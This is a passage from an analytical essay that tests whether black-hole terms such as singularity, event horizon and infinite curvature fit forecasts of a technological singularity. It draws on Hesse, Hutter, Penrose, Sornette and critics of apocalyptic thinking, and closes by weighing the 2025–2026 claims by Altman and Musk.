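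Hesse also looked down each column and required the shared features to have a causal connection with the feature being inferred, because a long list of agreements is not enough. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might support life because, like the Earth, they orbit the Sun, turn on an axis and in some cases have moons. The strength of his argument depends on the connection between those features and life on Earth.

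The table applies Hesse's method to black holes and technology. The verdicts are this report's, not Hesse's, and several of the writers on technology would probably dispute them.

| Feature | Black hole | Technology | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite quantities | Curvature grows without limit in the simplest solution | Everything stays finite in most forecasts | Differ |
| One-way boundary | Nothing that crosses can return or send a signal out | Messages could still pass, and a return might be possible | Differ on messages, unknown on return |
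| Dependence on the observer | Falling in looks different from inside and outside | So would a rapid improvement of minds | Agree in part |
| Loss of predictability | The equations hold at the horizon and stop at the singularity | People might or might not be able to understand superhuman minds | Unknown |
| Kind of support | A theorem with stated conditions | An extrapolation, or an argument about machines | Differ |

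### From infinite curvature to IQ

The comparison with IQ is meant to replace the missing infinity, but IQ loses its meaning at very high scores because there is nobody left to compare the person with. The score measures a person's rank in a population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. A score of 200 would belong to about one person in 76 billion, and only about 8 billion people are alive. A machine could go past the top of the scale without anything in the world breaking down, just as a fever can exceed a thermometer's range. Curvature near a singularity, by contrast, remains well defined at every point that a falling traveller reaches, however large it gets.

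### Who can see whom

A black hole's horizon blocks signals in one direction only. Someone who has fallen in can still see light from outside, but nobody outside can see her. Similarly, people after a technological singularity could read the records of people before it, but not the reverse. But this is true of any two dates, because records pass only from earlier people to later ones. Historians today can read letters from 1900, for example.

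Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagined "insiders", minds running as software on ever faster computers, living at the same time as "outsiders", people with ordinary brains. The insiders could slow down and send information as fast as the outsiders could absorb it. The capacity of the human brain limits communication in this case, whereas no signal can leave a black hole.

Hutter also argued that the insiders' society might come to look like random noise. The insiders would have good reasons to compress what they store, and a fully compressed file is indistinguishable from noise. From outside, their world might then resemble "a black hole watched from a safe distance". But anyone with the right program can unpack a compressed file, so the outsiders would be cut off only if the insiders withheld the program or the contents were beyond human understanding even when unpacked.

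The closest match to a one-way boundary is Hutter's "outward explosion", in which the insiders turn more and more matter into computers. The outsiders could flee at first, but if the expansion approached the speed of light, they could no longer outrun it. This would trap them for much the same reason that a black hole traps light. The scenario is extreme, and most writers who use the image of the horizon don't mean anything like it.

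Hutter's analogy also partly holds for what insiders would notice. A person who falls through the horizon of a large black hole notices nothing special, and insiders might notice nothing special if their whole world sped up together. But observers far from a black hole see a falling clock run slower and slower, while Hutter's outsiders would see the insiders run faster and faster.

In the 1998 debate, the idea came up that people who improve their own minds can keep pushing back the limit of their foresight. A rocket accelerating steadily through empty space has a horizon that matches this idea better than a black hole's does. Light from beyond the rocket's horizon never catches up with it. At an acceleration equal to the Earth's gravity, the horizon trails about one light year behind. It exists only for the accelerating traveller and disappears if she turns off the engine, whereas all observers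 agree on where a black hole's event horizon is.

### A horizon under the name of a singularity

Vinge wrote of an opaque wall across the future, Kurzweil said that he meant an event horizon, and Yudkowsky used "event horizon" as the name of a school of thought. All three were describing a limit on what people can foresee from before the singularity. In general relativity, the event horizon is what limits an outside observer's view. The singularity lies behind the horizon and is where a path through spacetime ends.

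The analogy with physics is inexact about where prediction fails. The equations of general relativity still hold across a black hole's horizon and fail only at the singularity, whereas in the technological version prediction is supposed to become impossible at the horizon itself.

Whether people could understand superhuman minds is an open question, and Hesse's method shows why it can't be settled by analogy with black holes. The interior of a black hole can't be seen from outside because nothing travels faster than light. People might fail to understand a mind because its thoughts were too long, its concepts too strange or its aims unknown to them. None of these causes corresponds to the speed of light, so the behaviour of light provides no evidence about them.

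Ordinary chaos offers a more useful comparison. Sandberg describes Hamacher's economic model, in which producers keep reacting to the latest price and tiny uncertainties about the market can grow exponentially. If an error doubles every year, a forecaster whose data are accurate to 0.1% can predict almost nothing after ten years, and data a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only another ten. This prediction horizon arises without superhuman minds, and every equation in the model keeps working.

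In the physicists' sense, a singularity in human history would be the end of that history, as in extinction. Ulam's phrase about human affairs that "could not continue" comes closer to this than most of what later writers said, although he wrote before physicists defined singularities by paths that end. The claim that the future will be very hard to understand is much milder, and "horizon" would be a more accurate word for it.

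### A theorem and a trend

Anyone who denies the conclusion of Penrose's theorem, that some path ends, must reject one of its stated conditions, as the designers of regular black holes do. General relativity, the theory behind the theorem, had also passed independent tests by 1965, including its predictions for the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight.

Eden and colleagues set out the usual argument for a technological singularity in four steps:

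1. Technological progress has been accelerating for a long time.
2. There are good reasons to expect this to continue for at least several more decades.
3. If it does continue, it will transform our bodies, minds, societies and economies.
4. The transformation is therefore likely.

The argument is reasonable in form, but it depends mostly on its second step, which is itself a forecast. Doubters can reject that step without giving up any well-tested theory.

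Good's argument about machines that design better machines is closer in form to Penrose's, because it starts with a mechanism. Ord adds a theorem giving exact conditions for reaching infinity, but doubts that real machines would meet them. Penrose also had to assume that a trapped surface forms, but physicists could calculate how a collapsing star would produce one. Nobody has yet been able to calculate how machines would make each round of improvement shorter, with the time per round shrinking towards zero.

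### Infinity as a sign that a model has stopped working

A stronger version of the analogy needs neither horizons nor real infinities. Newton's law of gravity gives an infinite force between two point masses at zero distance. Astronomers still use it to send spacecraft to Saturn, and take the infinity to mean that the law doesn't apply at zero distance. Sandberg argued that we should read an infinity in a growth model the same way, as a likely sign that growth will change in kind or that something missing from the model will become important. Ord recommends the same attitude, and finds that futurists often use "singularity" with "an almost mystical undertone".

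Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, explain a singularity with a dripping tap. As a drop begins to fall, the neck of water holding it thins. This raises the stress on the neck, which makes water flow out of it faster, so it thins faster still. In the equations for a smooth fluid, the neck shrinks to zero width at a definite moment. The pressure from surface tension is inversely proportional to the neck's radius, so it would become infinite. But real water consists of molecules, and the equations stop working when the neck is only a few molecules wide. Once the drop separates, the same equations describe its fall well.

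A model can fail at one moment and be useful again immediately afterwards. Nothing in the mathematics implies that the failure would be permanent, though writers on technology tend to assume it would be.

Sornette and Cauwels use this approach to look for financial bubbles. When buyers imitate one another, a rising price attracts more buyers, and its growth rate begins to rise. Economists usually discard models whose values become infinite at a finite date, because the equations have no solution beyond it. Sornette and Cauwels think the breakdown "contains the really important information", because it marks when a crash or correction is most likely. They expect the real change to come slightly before the calculated date. In June 2005 Sornette and a colleague published a warning that the American housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and prices peaked in early 2006.

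This was an impressive forecast, but one success is weak evidence unless the failed warnings are also counted. The interval between a trend leaving its curve and the predicted singularity can also be much longer than "slightly" suggests. World population stopped following its hyperbola in the 1960s, about sixty years before the date on which the equation predicted an infinite population.

A change of regime may also happen more than once. Sandberg describes a model of cities in which large populations are disproportionately productive. If X is the size of the city, it grows according to

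dX/dt = (Y/E)X^β − (R/E)X,

where Y sets the supply of resources, R is the cost of maintaining the city and E the cost of enlarging it. If β is greater than 1 and the city is large enough to cover its costs, it heads for infinity at a definite date. The model's designers expect resources to run short first, and the city then declines unless an innovation resets the conditions and starts a new cycle. The time between innovations is proportional to 1/X^(β − 1), where X is now the size at the start of the cycle. With β at 1.2, a city ten times as large has only 63% as long to find the next one. In this model the infinity stands for a series of narrow escapes that come closer and closer together.

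Bellina and colleagues are more sceptical. They say a singularity in historical data can be read either as a sign that growth must slow down or as a sign of a coming transformation. For the first reading, they quote the economist Roger Koppl and his co-authors, who wrote that a singularity "would be a regime change" and would mark where their model no longer applies. Koppl and his co-authors were unsure what a technological singularity would be like, and said it "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether".

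Bellina and colleagues object that the models leave out the things that would cause the change, such as limited resources, and so can't predict when it will happen. One equation for economic output per person became infinite in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but they consider this a coincidence.

Physicists disagree about whether infinities mean that a theory has failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on black holes, many think that singularities reveal a serious deficiency in general relativity, but others see the promise of physical phenomena unlike any yet known.

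Even so, this version passes Hesse's test better than the others do. A dripping tap, a housing bubble and a growing population share the same kind of cause: a quantity speeds up its own growth until something left out of the equation takes over. But this version applies only to models with an infinity in them, so neither Vinge, who had no equation, nor Kurzweil, whose curves are finite at every date, can appeal to it. It also can't be used to predict what will take over, which in the case of world population was smaller families.

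### The charge of apocalyptic thinking

Some critics care more about the metaphor's effect on readers than about its accuracy. In his essay *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann accused believers in the singularity of sloppy reasoning, wishful thinking and getting carried away by extrapolation. A year earlier he had described a habit he called "if and then", in which a writer says that if some technology arrives, then society will face a certain problem, and goes on to discuss the problem as if it were already here. This draws attention away from more immediate concerns.

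In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci made a fuller comparison of books by Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, people feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect one to replace it, and look forward to living there in new bodies. For the technologists, the new world is digital and the new body is a computer. Geraci wanted to explain these hopes, including how they help researchers win prestige and funding. He did not present the similarity as proof that the forecasts are false.

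Others have been blunter. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the journalist John Horgan described Yudkowsky and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead as smart people whose beliefs he found preposterous. One essay in the 2012 volume is titled "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that the belief depends on faith instead of reason. A reply by Vinge follows the essay.

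Yudkowsky had already complained in 2007 about this "dreaded fourth meaning" of the singularity, in which a reader picks up none of the actual arguments and concludes that some nerds have invented a religion. Kurzweil likewise insisted in his 2005 book that his expectations came from studying trends, not from faith. Eden thought critics were often attacking the plots of Hollywood films, in which machines hate people. He wrote that careful writers worry instead about machines that are indifferent to people.

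The defenders are right that a resemblance to religion doesn't refute an argument. Good's case for an intelligence explosion includes no paradise or new bodies, and its soundness depends on what machines can do. But the resemblance is a fair reason to check the evidence more carefully, since people judge poorly when they strongly want something to be true. The critics also didn't invent all of the resemblance. Eden and colleagues trace some of Kurzweil's language, including his definition of God as the end point of evolution, to the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

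The word "singularity" makes a forecast sound like a result in physics. But Sandberg noted that some people dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume a technological singularity must involve a mathematical infinity. A bad analogy can also shape people's thinking for a long time. In the nineteenth century, some physicists pictured atoms as tuning forks and searched the light from atoms for the patterns of musical harmonics. Quantum theory later explained that light differently.

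### Claims that it has already begun

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened an essay called *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." If the first half is taken literally, nobody could check it, because no measurement made at the time can show that a traveller has crossed an event horizon. It is testable only if Altman meant something else. He didn't specify any tests, so the ones below are suggestions.

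He may have meant that nobody can now stop the development of superhuman AI. A worldwide halt lasting decades would be strong evidence against this, and continued progress despite a determined attempt at a halt would be evidence for it. Continued progress shows very little if no one seriously tries to stop it. Hutter had raised the same difficulty in 2012, writing that a singularity might already be unavoidable. He compared society to a spaceship near a black hole that could escape in principle but doesn't have the engines. The comparison is apt, because a ship can be well outside the true point of no return and still need enormous thrust. To hover at twice the horizon's radius from the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, it would need to accelerate at about 137,000 times the Earth's gravity. But stopping AI would depend on laws, treaties and public opinion, and nobody knows how strong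 those could become.

If Altman meant that people can no longer foresee what will happen, his own essay is evidence against that claim. He predicted that 2026 would probably bring systems capable of novel insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. Mathematical results from 2026 have already borne out the first prediction, so he was not facing an opaque wall, at least over a year or two.

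Altman's claim that a takeoff has started is the easiest to test. If it is true, AI will do a rising share of AI research, and this will make progress faster than it would otherwise have been. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic sped up in late 2025, probably in large part because of AI, is evidence for the claim. The same pattern at several companies over several years would be much stronger evidence. Altman described the change as one smooth curve, which fits a takeoff better than it fits a boundary.

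In January 2026, Elon Musk posted on X that we have entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as Fair Observer reported. This would be a strange claim in physics, because a traveller's path ends at a singularity, so she couldn't report having reached it. She could, however, cross a horizon and report that to companions inside it.

Each meaning of the word would need different evidence. If Musk meant runaway growth, the growth rate of some measure of AI's abilities should keep rising, and the time between generations of machines should keep shrinking. A single fast year would not be enough, because an exponential curve can look the same for a while. If he meant that people can no longer foresee what comes next, forecasts made in January 2026 for the end of the year should have been much less accurate than earlier one-year forecasts.

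Fair Observer defines the singularity as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself faster than people can understand or control. By December 2026, AI still lacked the all-round superiority that this definition seems to require, so on that reading Musk's announcement was premature. The article illustrates the coming change with the story of grains of wheat that double on each square of a chessboard, but this is ordinary exponential growth, which has no point where a singularity begins.
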